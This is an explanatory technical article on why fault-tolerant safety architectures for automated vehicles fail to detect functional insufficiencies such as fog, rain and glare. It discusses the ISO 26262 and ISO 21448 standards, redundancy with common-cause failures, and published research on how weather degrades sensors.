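# Why automated-driving safety architectures miss extreme weather and algorithm limitations

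## Faults, functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions. Driver assistance does less and needs human supervision. Both can become dangerous when a part fails, such as when a sensor stops working, a message is corrupted or a computer crashes. They can also become dangerous while every part is working, because fog hides an obstacle from the camera or a learned model (software that gets its rules from examples instead of from a programmer) misclassifies an object in the image.

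The car industry treats faults and functional insufficiencies as separate problems, each with its own standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers broken parts and faulty software. ISO 21448, whose first full edition appeared only in 2022, covers danger that arises without any malfunction. Most safety architectures for automated vehicles, meaning the checks, backups and emergency responses that surround the driving software, grew out of the approach in ISO 26262. This is a large part of why they miss extreme weather and the limits of algorithms.

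### From sensor to brakes

An ADS works in stages. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the surroundings. Perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Planning software uses that list to choose a path and a speed, and control software converts the choice into steering, throttle and brake commands. Each stage relies largely on the previous stage's output, so the plan will not account for a car that is missing from the object list.

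SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 1 the system shares steering and speed control with the driver. At Level 2 it handles both while the driver monitors the road. At Level 3 the system also monitors the road, but a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system handles problems without human help, and a Level 5 system does so everywhere. The term ADS covers Levels 3 to 5.

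Every system below Level 5 has an operational design domain (ODD), which consists of the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its developers specified it. The ODD can also include conditions of the vehicle itself, such as its computing capacity or sensor range.

A Level 4 car is following another car at speed on a motorway. For simplicity, suppose it does this with one forward camera. The car ahead then disappears from the object list, which could happen in two ways.

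### A cable fails

In the first case, the plug at the back of the camera works loose. The vocabulary part of ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), has a term for each step. The loose plug is a *fault*, an "abnormal condition that can cause an element or an item to fail". (An element is any component; an item is a system that provides some function of the vehicle.) The perception software keeps reading a memory buffer that has received no new image for half a second. This is an *error*, a discrepancy between a value in the system and the true or specified one. Because of the fault, the camera has stopped delivering images, which is a *failure*. The failure becomes a *hazard*, a potential source of harm, once the car no longer brakes for the vehicle in front.

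ISO 26262 covers both random hardware failures, such as a failed plug, and systematic ones, such as a software bug in every copy of a product. It uses "functional safety" to mean the absence of unreasonable risk from either. Both kinds of failure tend to leave traces inside the electronics, such as missing images or a frozen message counter. An engineer who knows what a component should do can write a test to detect when it stops doing it.

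### Fog comes down

Suppose the camera is plugged back in and the car drives into fog. The images arrive on time and uncorrupted, and they accurately show a grey scene, but the detector finds no car in them. The planner's input therefore shows an empty lane, and the planner may well speed the car up to its set cruising speed.

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) describes this case with a different causal chain. The fog is a *triggering condition*, a specific condition of the driving scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. It acts on a *functional insufficiency*, here the short range of the camera and detector in poor visibility. The empty object list is an *output insufficiency* of the perception element. It can endanger people by itself or only in combination with insufficiencies elsewhere, such as one in a second sensor that should have kept track of the car. The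 *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards of this kind.

| | Loose cable | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 |
| What starts it | Fault: the plug comes loose | Triggering condition: fog covers the road |
| What it needs | Nothing further | Functional insufficiency: short detection range in fog |
| Inside the system | Error (an outdated image), then failure (no images) | Output insufficiency (no car in the object list) |
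| On the road | The car does not brake | The car does not brake |
| State of the parts | One is broken | All work as specified |

Triggering conditions include circumstances other than weather, and the resulting mistake can be a false detection as well as a missed object. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle and brakes for it. The triggering condition is the circumstance that caused the misidentification, and the functional insufficiency is the perception software's low accuracy. Several triggering conditions, such as fog, can build up gradually.

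Under ISO 26262, an error can come from a fault or from "unforeseen operating conditions". An object list that omits a car that is really there is therefore an error, with or without fog. The chains diverge at the failure, which ISO defines as the end of an intended behaviour through a fault. The foggy case involves no fault and so no failure, which means a mechanism that waits for a component to fail does not react.

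When an ADS cannot finish its trip, it should reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash and is the counterpart of the "safe state" in ISO 26262. ISO describes the fallback that leads there as a response to a failure, a detected functional insufficiency or detected potentially hazardous behaviour. A fairly simple check can detect a stopped camera feed, but fog requires a check that can recognise when a technically perfect picture has become useless.

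Restricting the ODD does not solve this problem. If a developer excludes dense fog, the car must still detect the fog to recognise that it has left its ODD. A car can also meet a triggering condition while inside its ODD. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a study for the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes a Level 3 system that is on a highway in good weather, as specified, when it meets glare that exceeds what its front camera can handle.

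### Specification and performance

A functional insufficiency can lie in what the engineers wrote down or in what the technology can do. Some invented but plausible numbers make the difference clearer. The car travels at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Leaving out reaction time, it needs

v² / 2a = 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres

to stop. In clear air the detector picks up a stationary car at 150 metres, but in this fog it manages only 50. If the car ahead has come to rest at the tail of a queue, braking begins 25 metres too late and the impact happens at about 62 km/h.

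The 50-metre range is a *performance insufficiency*, a limit of technical capability. ISO's examples include limits on perception range, computing performance and actuation. A missing requirement linking speed to visibility would be an *insufficiency of specification*. ISO gives a similar example, an adaptive cruise control whose incomplete specification of following distance leaves the car too close to the one in front. Another is an uncommon road sign that the specification omits, so the system cannot process it properly.

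Both descriptions are true of the car in fog. A sensor that reaches 100 metres in fog would solve the problem, and so would a rule that limits the car to 86 km/h, from which it can stop in 48 metres. The label engineers choose can depend on which solution they have in mind.

Fog is not a triggering condition in itself; whether it becomes one depends on the vehicle's speed. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) turns the definition into a test that simulates a scenario from start to end. The scenario counts as a triggering condition if at any moment it exposes an insufficiency that violates a safety constraint, written as g < 0. If g is the detection distance minus the stopping distance, then at 108 km/h g is 50 − 75 = −25 metres, and the fog is a triggering condition. At 86 km/h, g is 50 − 48 = 2 metres, and the same fog is harmless. The paper applies the term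 to a whole scenario, while ISO reserves it for a specific condition within one. ISO's narrower usage better suits a run-time monitor, a component that watches the driving system during operation and signals when it may no longer be safe. Such a monitor can estimate visibility, but it cannot replay the scenario to determine its outcome.

These terms vary across the literature. The ISO (2021) draft of ISO 21448 used "performance limitation" where the final text uses "performance insufficiency", and Becker and colleagues write "triggering event" instead of "triggering condition".

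### Why a functional insufficiency is not just another fault

ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses faults that make the system deviate from it. A detector can lose cars in fog without deviating from its intended function, even when every component meets its specification. This could still be called a design defect, and therefore a systematic fault, which ISO 26262 already covers. ISO acknowledges in the introduction to ISO 21448 that functional insufficiencies could be read this way, but says that the measures against them are different.

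The boundary between functional safety and safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) has moved over time. In the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, a note to the definition of failure named incorrect specification as a source of failure. ISO deleted that note in 2018 and a year later issued a preliminary version of ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, which dealt with Levels 1 and 2. The 2022 edition extended the scope to every level of automation. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) describes functional safety as concerned with malfunctioning components inside the vehicle, while SOTIF also considers external conditions, such as direct sunlight that blinds a camera.

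ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on situational awareness derived from complex sensors and processing algorithms. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while supervising a Level 2 system. It does not cover cyberattacks, or functions such as airbags for which engineers already have well-trusted methods. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a learned estimator for a battery's state of charge, does not apply ISO 21448 because the estimator uses no complex sensors.

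The separation affects how carefully engineers examine a part. Under ISO 26262, they rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability, and use these ratings to derive an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the most demanding. A "QM" rating is below A and means that ordinary quality management is enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a component with a QM rating can still contribute to a hazard when no fault is present. The rating reflects how much harm a malfunction could do, so it is a poor guide to the harm a part could do when it works as designed but perceives the road incorrectly.

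ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI elements such as trained models. It tailors and extends the two older standards, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). It also describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a safety argument.

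The split looks likely to last. The draft of ISO 26262's guideline volume, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10*, went to ballot in October 2026. Its scope excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they work without faults. The working draft for a second edition of ISO 21448, dated July 2026, still excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers.

### The dirty lens

Mud on the camera lens doesn't fit neatly into either chain. The mud comes from outside, like fog, and the camera's electronics work properly. But it sits on the component and stays there after the weather clears, so it might count as an abnormal condition of the camera.

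*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of what can go wrong with outward-facing sensors, sorts such cases by root cause. It assigns contamination on a radar's cover to ISO 21448 because the contamination is an environmental condition that exposes a performance limit. A fractured lens that lets in moisture falls under both standards, since the crack is a hardware fault and the condensation is environmental. Sensors that drift out of calibration with age may fall under either one, depending on the safety analysis. Sensor degradation, which NHTSA defines as a gradual decline away from nominal output, is generally hard to classify because there is no obvious moment when a working part becomes faulty.

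Sorting problems by root cause helps divide up the work, but someone has to decide which cause is the root. If a camera lens is dirty because the washer pump has failed, the cause is a fault. If the washer works but the mud is too thick for it, the cleaning system has a performance insufficiency. The camera image is the same in both cases. ISO's overview of causes places the effects of a vehicle's surroundings, including weather, within the scope of both standards. This overlap creates a risk that the functional safety team and the SOTIF team will each assume the other has dealt with those effects.

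### Four areas of scenarios

Engineers can list the ways a cable may fail, because they designed the cable. Nobody designed the weather or the behaviour of other drivers. ISO 21448 therefore sorts driving scenarios by two questions, whether the developers know of the scenario and whether the system behaves hazardously in it. The answers give four areas:

- Area 1: known, not hazardous
- Area 2: known, hazardous
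- Area 3: unknown, hazardous
- Area 4: unknown, not hazardous

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) summarises the aim of the SOTIF process as evaluating and reducing the risk in Areas 2 and 3. The foggy motorway scenario starts in Area 3 if no one at the company has thought about what this detector does in fog. It moves to Area 2 when a test drive or an analysis reveals it. The developers then add the speed rule, or exclude fog from the ODD and give the car a way to recognise it. Once they have shown that the measure works, the scenario belongs in Area 1. Area 4 might hold some odd pattern of drizzle and streetlight that the detector happens to handle well, which the SOTIF process does not try to find.

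Discovery therefore makes Area 2 larger for a while, and a long list of known hazards may reflect a diligent search more than a bad system. Becker and colleagues analyzed a generic Level 3 highway system, considering only keeping and changing lanes. They identified 59 potential triggering events from limits of sensors, algorithms and other parts of the system, another 22 from foreseeable misuse, and 126 possible countermeasures. They did this analysis on paper, with no simulation or road testing, so the counts don't measure how often any of these events occur.

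To help the search, they also compiled 210 scenario variables, drawn partly from records of fatal crashes. If each variable could only be present or absent, there would be about 10⁶³ combinations. Most would be absurd or irrelevant, but no test programme could cover even the rest. The industry experts the team interviewed agreed that developers are unlikely ever to empty Area 3. Whatever remains there at release adds to the vehicle's residual risk. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 has a new clause on activities after release.

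## How fault-tolerant architectures work and what they fail to notice

No developer will find every hazardous scenario before release, so a vehicle needs ways to detect problems while driving. Most of these come from fault tolerance, the branch of engineering that keeps a system safe or running after part of it has failed. They are mature and good at finding faults, but the car on the foggy motorway has no fault, even though it is closing in on a stationary car that its detector can't yet see.

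### Checks on timing, data and computation

A watchdog timer is a countdown that a program has to restart at regular intervals. The restart signal, or heartbeat, is its only input. If the perception software hangs, the heartbeat stops, the countdown reaches zero, and the watchdog resets the processor or reports a failure to the rest of the vehicle. This works only if a program that sends heartbeats is also doing useful work. In fog, the camera might still deliver 30 images a second and the software might process each one in time, so the countdown would never reach zero even if the software missed objects on the road.

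Checksums detect errors in data sent between components. The sender computes a short number from a message's contents and attaches it, usually with a running counter. The receiver repeats the computation and discards the message if the results differ. A gap in the count means a message was lost. After several errors in a row, the receiver treats the sender as failed. These checks can't detect contents that were already wrong when the sender computed the checksum. If perception software misses every object in fog, it sends the planner an empty object list with a valid checksum, and the planner accepts it.

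Lockstep processors detect hardware faults that occur during computation. Two cores receive the same inputs and run the same program, and a comparator circuit checks that their outputs match. If a voltage dip or a stray particle upsets one core, the outputs differ and the chip signals an error, which typically leads to a reset or a safe state. Lockstep doesn't detect software bugs, because both cores make the same mistake. It also doesn't detect a perception failure in fog, because both cores process the same grey image and produce the same empty list of detected objects.

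Range and plausibility checks examine the values themselves. A range check compares a value, such as an image's average brightness or an object's speed, with fixed limits. A plausibility check compares values with each other or with physics, and would reject a car that appeared to jump 40 metres between two images. These checks catch stuck sensors, short circuits and extreme outputs, and the system then drops the value or substitutes an estimate. They can miss wrong values that look normal. A grey image can have ordinary brightness, and motorway cameras very often report an empty lane. Engineers could add a rule that raises an alarm whenever a tracked car vanishes from the list, but it would also fire whenever a car took an exit or passed behind a lorry, and it would miss a stationary car that the detector had never picked up.

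A range check with a lower limit on image contrast would respond to fog. To set that limit, engineers have to know how much contrast the detector needs at a given speed, which means measuring its performance. The range check then becomes a simple visibility monitor.

*The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) surveys architectures and proposes a new one. It examines a published set of protective patterns, including sanity checks, heartbeats and condition monitoring, and concludes that none of them can detect a missing object, a wrong estimate of an object's state or a misjudged stretch of drivable road.

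The distinction between a running component and a well-performing one is decades old. In *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles*, Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues describe early experimental vehicles whose software collected heartbeats and message counters separately from "quality measures". The quality measures concerned control, for example how far the car strayed from its intended path. They would look excellent in the foggy case because the car precisely follows a path that leads to the obstacle.

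### Votes, checkers and fallbacks

In a redundant architecture with voting, three channels perform the same task, and a voter compares their whole results and passes on any result that at least two channels agree on. The system can therefore keep going if one channel deviates. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) compared such arrangements of sensors and microcontrollers using a Markov model, which tracks the probability of moving from working states to failed ones over time. For systems with three sensors and three microcontrollers, it found two-out-of-three voting at both stages the most suitable for fault-tolerant operation. It ruled out purely parallel arrangements, which have no majority to validate their inputs against.

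Majority voting works only if most channels are right, or at least if the wrong ones don't agree with each other. In fog, three identical cameras can all miss the same obstacle and vote unanimously that the lane is empty. Hanselaar and colleagues note that a pair of identical channels that shuts down on disagreement has the same problem, because both channels fail in the same way and so don't disagree.

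In a doer/checker design, the doer is the full driving system, which is large and partly learned, and it proposes a path. The checker is a much smaller program that receives the path and a world model, meaning the current picture of the road with its objects and their predicted movements. It tests whether the path would break a safety rule such as a minimum distance. If so, it blocks the path and brakes or activates a simple fallback planner. The design assumes that safety rules are much simpler than driving, so engineers can verify the checker thoroughly and accept a lower integrity level for the doer.

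A checker can catch some functional insufficiencies. For example, if the planner tends to cut in too closely, its plan violates the distance rule even though no component has failed. But the checker depends on the accuracy of its world model. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a well-known set of such rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). For a stationary car ahead, RSS requires at least the full stopping distance, which is 75 metres in this example before any allowance for reaction time. If the car is missing from the object list, the checker has no distance to compare with that figure and approves the path.

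A more ambitious checker has its own sensors. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a "safety supervisor" that receives the main channel's error flags and watchdog reports, compares the planned path with the car's actual movement, and makes its own risk estimate from separate sensors. Whether this helps in fog depends on the type of sensor. With a second camera, the supervisor would still approve the path, but a radar might detect the stationary car in time.

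Fallback channels deal with what happens after a failure. A Level 2 system can be fail-silent, meaning it switches off and leaves the driving to the supervising human. A system that drives without supervision has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working until the car reaches a safe state. In *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, Schmid, Fritzsch and Hellhake (2021) conclude from this that the vehicle must tolerate any single electrical or electronic failure, so it needs redundant steering, braking, sensors and control algorithms. Full duplication is expensive, and *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020) describes a cheaper design in which an arbitration logic chooses among several fallback modes, depending on the state of the control units, data buses and redundant power supply.

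Engineers can verify such logic with model checking, an exhaustive computer search through the states a system can reach. The result covers the failures in the model and usually depends on an assumption about how many occur together. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Terechko and colleagues, 2020) reviews one design that runs two different channels on separate platforms and stays operational after a single failure in one of them. Fog causes no such failure, so every unit reports that it is healthy, the arbitration logic stays in normal mode, and the backup channel remains idle. Activating the backup would not help if it relies on the same kind of camera.

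### What a specification can't reveal

All of these mechanisms compare what a part does with some statement of what it should do. The statement may be a deadline, a checksum, the output of an identical copy or a rule about distances. Suppose B is the set of things the system actually does, S the set its specification allows, and N the set that is safe on the road. Fault tolerance relies on a two-part argument:

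B ⊆ S and S ⊆ N, therefore B ⊆ N.

The checks test whether B lies within S while the car is driving. The engineers decided during development that S lies within N, and comparing B with S can't reveal a mistake in that decision. The missing rule linking speed to visibility is one such mistake.

Bagschik and colleagues analysed an unmanned vehicle designed to follow road workers along the hard shoulder of a motorway at up to 6.5 mph. In some scenarios, nothing failed, but the workers' responsibilities were so unclear that someone could have activated unmanned driving where it was forbidden. They argue that analysing only failures would have left such hazards "in high quality software running on fail-safe or fail-operational hardware".

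Performance insufficiencies are a little different, because the specification may be good. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (Balu, Geissler et al., 2025) reproduces a requirement from a case study of Apollo, an open driving platform. Under this requirement, if rain degrades the camera's obstacle detection, the degradation must not lead to an incorrect estimate of the state of vehicles or other obstacles. A car that overlooks a lorry in the rain violates the requirement. But a monitor could detect the violation only if it had the lorry's position, and the car's information about lorries comes from the same perception that missed it.

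During test drives, the human supervisor fills this gap by watching the vehicle's surroundings. Hanselaar and colleagues argue that without a supervisor, a vehicle needs at least two different driving channels and a way to compare them. Even then, a disagreement between channels reveals a problem but not which channel is wrong.

Cases that fault detection misses are common, at least in testing. Hanselaar and colleagues cite an analysis of disengagements, the moments when automated driving ends during a supervised test. It attributed 14% to faults and 69% to functional insufficiencies. Many disengagements are precautionary, so these shares are weak evidence about what causes crashes, but they suggest that most problems come from functional insufficiencies.

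### Two channels in the same fog

The usual remedy for an unreliable component is to add another. If each misses an obstacle once in a thousand times and the misses are independent, both will miss it once in a million. Törngren and colleagues point out that ISO 26262's hazard analysis makes a related assumption, that faults are independent of the driving situation. A plug, for example, can work loose in any weather. But performance limitations show up in particular situations, and two sensors on one car are always in the same situation, so their misses may not be independent.

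The following numbers are invented for illustration. Two camera channels each miss a stopped car with probability 0.001 in clear air and 0.2 in fog. Fog is present in 1% of encounters. Within each kind of weather, the channels err independently.

| | Clear air | Fog | All encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| One given channel misses | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.00299 |
| Both channels miss | 0.000001 | 0.04 | 0.000401 |

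An engineer who knows only the average miss rate would square it:

0.00299² ≈ 0.000009, or about 9 in a million.

The true figure weights each kind of weather separately:

0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.2² ≈ 0.000401, or about 400 in a million.

This is about 45 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of encounters in fog. It is a common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent channels fail for one shared reason. The two channels have no electrical connection and share no software bug, but fog degrades both at once.

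The second channel is still worth having, since a single camera would miss about 2,990 cars in a million. Adding a third camera and taking a majority vote would miss more cars than using two and braking whenever either one reports an obstacle. With voting, the system misses a car whenever at least two cameras do, which happens in about 1,040 encounters in a million. However, voting ignores a false alarm from a single camera.

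Much of the optimism about redundancy depends on the squared figure. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), written at Intel, proposes one sensing channel with cameras and another with radar and lidar. Each would go 10,000 hours on average between dangerous failures. Weast calculates that the combination would go 100 million hours if the channels are independent, which exceeds a target of 10 million. Applying the factor of 45 from the foggy example reduces this to about 2.2 million hours, below the target. The real factor for cameras and radar could be much smaller, but the calculation doesn't include one.

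Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider three sensing subsystems that decide by majority vote. They require only that errors be approximately independent, meaning that the probability of two subsystems erring together is at most c times the product of their individual error probabilities. The two cameras in fog meet that condition only if c is at least 45. Their result lets developers validate a sensing system with far less data if they can justify a small c.

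Assuming that redundant subsystems err independently can greatly reduce the test data they need. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) calculated that two independent subsystems could cut test data by a factor of roughly 28,700 in the most favourable case. They then tested whether neural networks err independently by training them to classify handwritten characters and small photographs, varying the training data, architecture and starting weights. The errors of even the most dissimilar networks had a correlation close to 0.60, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

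For comparison, the correlation in the foggy example is about 0.13. If two channels had the same average miss rate of 0.00299 but a correlation of 0.60, they would miss the same 1,800 or so cars in a million, roughly 200 times the number given by squaring the miss rate. Small classification tasks are very different from driving, so 0.60 is not an estimate for a real vehicle. The experiment does show that developing networks separately doesn't guarantee that they make different mistakes. Special training reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse.

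### Sensors that fail differently

Redundancy can still help against functional insufficiencies. ISO 21448 treats diverse sensors as a design measure. If a camera's weakness in fog can hurt someone only when a second sensor is also weak in fog, a developer can choose a second sensor that isn't.

The illustrative numbers show how much this can achieve. Replace one of the cameras with a radar that misses 0.002 of stopped cars in any weather. In clear air it is twice as bad as the camera. Yet both channels now miss only

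0.99 × 0.001 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.002 ≈ 0.000006,

or 6 cars in a million, compared with 400 for the two cameras. For this purpose, having different weaknesses matters more than being accurate on average.

In practice, a single weather condition can degrade several kinds of sensor at once. Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, therefore insist that a test of a triggering condition must degrade every sensor on the vehicle at the same time and with equal realism. Degrading the camera while leaving the radar perfect would give inaccurate results.

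Another test simulated a shorter visual range by deleting all lidar points beyond a chosen distance. No runs ended in a collision when the cutoff was 45 metres or more, but about two thirds did at 30 metres and all did at 20 metres. A lidar message is still well-formed without its distant points, so checks on timing and data integrity would find no fault in any of these runs.

Gottschalk and colleagues tested a toy version of sensor diversity by giving each network a different two-dimensional view of the same three-dimensional digit. This reduced the correlation between the networks' errors more efficiently than separate training did, but not enough to cut the required test data as much as full independence would.

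Different types of sensors can also disagree. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't, either the camera has missed a real obstacle or the radar has produced a false detection. A checker that always acts on the more pessimistic sensor will brake for false detections, which is dangerous on a motorway, while one that requires both sensors to agree will again miss cars in fog.

### What published architectures cover

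Törngren and colleagues list the sources of hazardous events and state whether the main channel, the safety supervisor, or both should detect each one during driving. Both are responsible for detecting random hardware faults and systematic faults in the main channel. Neither is responsible for detecting common-cause faults, for which the list refers only to good practice during design. Performance limitations are marked for further investigation. Törngren and colleagues think a supervisor with simpler and more defensive perception might catch some of these limitations, but they expect it to create new hazards through false alarms.

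Hanselaar and colleagues designed the Safety Shell architecture specifically for functional insufficiencies. It runs two or more complete driving channels, preferably quite different ones, and tests every channel's planned path against every channel's world model. If the path in use looks dangerous, the system calculates the last moment at which emergency braking would still prevent the harm. Until shortly before that moment, it can either wait for the preferred channel to correct itself or switch to another channel that can continue the journey.

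They compared it with other designs in simulation, at speeds from 29 to 90 km/h. In the tests summarised below, the affected channels either failed to detect a road user or placed one in the wrong position for the whole run.

| Architecture | Collisions, one channel affected | Collisions, two channels affected |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 100% | 100% |
| Doer and checker with separate world models | 0% | 100% |
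| Two world models fused for planning | 0% | 100% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% |
| Doer checked against three world models (RSS rules) | 0% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 0% |

Every design with a second world model coped with an insufficiency in the first channel, but every design with only two world models lost that protection when both channels had the same insufficiency. The designs in the last two rows scored perfectly because the third channel was never affected. Fog that degraded all three channels would presumably cause collisions again. In another test, one channel missed a pedestrian and the other missed a car, and every design with at least two channels avoided a collision, which supports the case for diversity.

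The designs differed more in how often they could continue the journey. When the second channel reported a pedestrian who wasn't there, the simple doer/checker and the RSS design braked at 8 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop. The Safety Shell reached its destination in all of these runs. Its developers warn against generalising from ten kinds of test to real traffic.

The Autonomous, an alliance of companies and researchers, published an industry survey of architectures in late 2023, which Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024* (2024) summarises. The survey compared designs on six attributes, including SOTIF, and the best candidates combined a doer, a checker and a fallback. The advantages given in the summary are availability and an easier division of integrity levels under ISO 26262, both of which concern faults. The survey's conclusion is unsurprising, since TTTech Auto, the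 supplier that initiated The Autonomous, promotes a similar arrangement of primary, monitoring, fallback and decision subsystems in *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4*.

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* reports that the driving-system developer has built one development vehicle that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone, and that it plans to combine the two systems in its production vehicle. This design separates the sensors more than merging them all into one world model would, because each system has to work without the other. It still doesn't establish how often the two systems would fail together in a snowstorm.

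That number is hard to obtain for any design. Hanselaar and colleagues know of no method for measuring how different two driving channels are, or how far their undiscovered insufficiencies overlap. One of The Autonomous's next topics is how to argue for "sufficient independence".

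## What rain, fog, snow and glare do to sensors and braking

How often two kinds of sensor fail together in a snowstorm depends on how snow affects each one. A camera records ambient light. A lidar sends out pulses of infrared light and times the echoes, and a car radar does much the same with radio waves about 4 millimetres long. Water and ice can degrade all three, but in different ways and to very different degrees. They also make the road slippery, which affects braking even when the sensors detect everything.

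### How fog weakens light

As light travels through fog, the share that remains after a distance d is

T = e^(−αd),

where α, the extinction coefficient, measures how dense the fog is. Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance over which 5% of the light remains, so α = ln(20) / V, or about 3 / V. A visibility of 50 metres gives an α of about 0.06 per metre.

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice. If the target is 50 metres away, the returning pulse keeps

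e^(−2 × 0.06 × 50) = e^(−6) ≈ 0.0025,

or about 0.25% of the energy it would keep in clear air. The light that reaches a camera crosses the fog only once, but the fog also scatters daylight into the lens and lays a grey veil over the picture. The contrast between a car and its background shrinks in proportion to T, to 5% at 50 metres.

Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, built a dataset of simulated drives with three densities of fog. The formula gives these values for them:

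| Visibility | α per metre | Camera contrast left at 50 m | Lidar energy left from a target at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 0.018 | 41% | 17% |
| 100 m | 0.030 | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 0.060 | 5% | 0.25% |

These percentages alone don't give the detection range, which also depends on the sensor's sensitivity, the weakest signal the software can use, and the target. A reflective number plate might return enough light to be detected where a black bumper doesn't.

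### Cameras

Panwar and colleagues gave each simulated drive a clear version and three foggy ones, so that only the fog differed. They then tested a camera-based vehicle detector trained on clear images. The detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by missed vehicles and false detections, fell from 0.692 in clear air to 0.561, 0.459 and 0.272 as the fog thickened, a loss of 19% to 61%. In the thickest fog the detector found about 25% of the vehicles, compared with 62% in clear air. False detections rose much less, so the typical error was a vehicle missing from the object list.

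Much of this loss came from the training data. When Panwar and colleagues trained the same kind of detector on foggy images, it scored 0.693, 0.716 and 0.647 in the three fogs, presumably because it had learned to use faint outlines that the first detector missed. But they trained and tested it on the same simulated fog, which is an easier test than real fog that was not in its training data. Even then, it detected almost no vehicles more than 50 metres away in the thickest fog.

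They also tried software that removes haze from an image before detection, but the best version recovered only a third to a half of the detection performance lost to fog. The method that reproduced the clear image most faithfully was no better for detection than a simple technique from 2009, so an image that looks clear to an engineer is weak evidence that the detector can use it.

Rain can blur a camera's image both by filling the air and by wetting the glass. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, separated the two effects at an outdoor site run by Britain's National Physical Laboratory and the Met Office. From January 2022 to March 2024, cameras, lidars and radars there recorded fixed targets up to 250 metres away while instruments at several points measured the weather. In the first of two spells of rain on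 one October day, the image lost sharpness as the rain grew heavier, peaking at 112 millimetres per hour, about as heavy as British rain gets. The second spell stayed below 7 millimetres per hour, yet drops on the camera's window sometimes blurred the image more than the earlier downpour had.

The true effect was probably worse than the published values indicate, because Smith and colleagues left out images in which drops hid the test chart or the contrast was too low to measure, and because the heaviest rain fell before sunrise, when the camera could detect little anyway.

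Low sun can saturate a camera's pixels. Each pixel has a maximum value, and where the light exceeds it, the image turns a uniform white. If the camera shortens its exposure to compensate, objects in shadow may disappear. At the British site, a camera overexposed the white areas of its target as the light changed after a foggy sunrise.

Bright conditions can also make a system miss an object without spoiling the image. In *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) discuss a 2016 Tesla crash in which the camera system did not recognise a white lorry trailer against a bright sky. They attribute the failure to the recognition software, which could not pick out the trailer's features. Dense fog instead affects the light itself, leaving the software with too little to recognise. They used this distinction to list 87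 possible triggering conditions for a Level 3 vehicle, tested 20 in the field, and found that eight produced risky behaviour.

### Lidar

Droplets weaken lidar pulses and also reflect them. A droplet close to the sensor can return a stronger echo than a distant car, and the lidar then records a point in mid-air instead of the car. Panwar and colleagues included this effect in a simulation. At a visibility of 50 metres, the simulated lidar returned essentially nothing from beyond about 36 metres, the distance at which a pulse keeps 1.3% of its clear-air energy. Snowflakes also reflect the pulses, and the review *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* lists false detections as one result.

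Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, measured this effect on a closed test track in South Korea. A car with two lidars on its roof drove towards a stationary car in heavy fog, and satellite positioning gave the true distance between them. Across 14 recordings, the detector first found the stationary car at 27 to 47 metres, less than the 75 metres the car in the motorway example needs to stop. On some approaches the detector missed the stationary car or reported an object where there was only fog, and its output gave no sign of the mistake.

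The sensor fusion review cites a study in which lidar recorded no points beyond 20 metres when visibility was 50 metres. That is a little over half the range in the simulation. The sensors and targets differed, so a developer can't assume that the range in fog from someone else's test applies to their own lidar.

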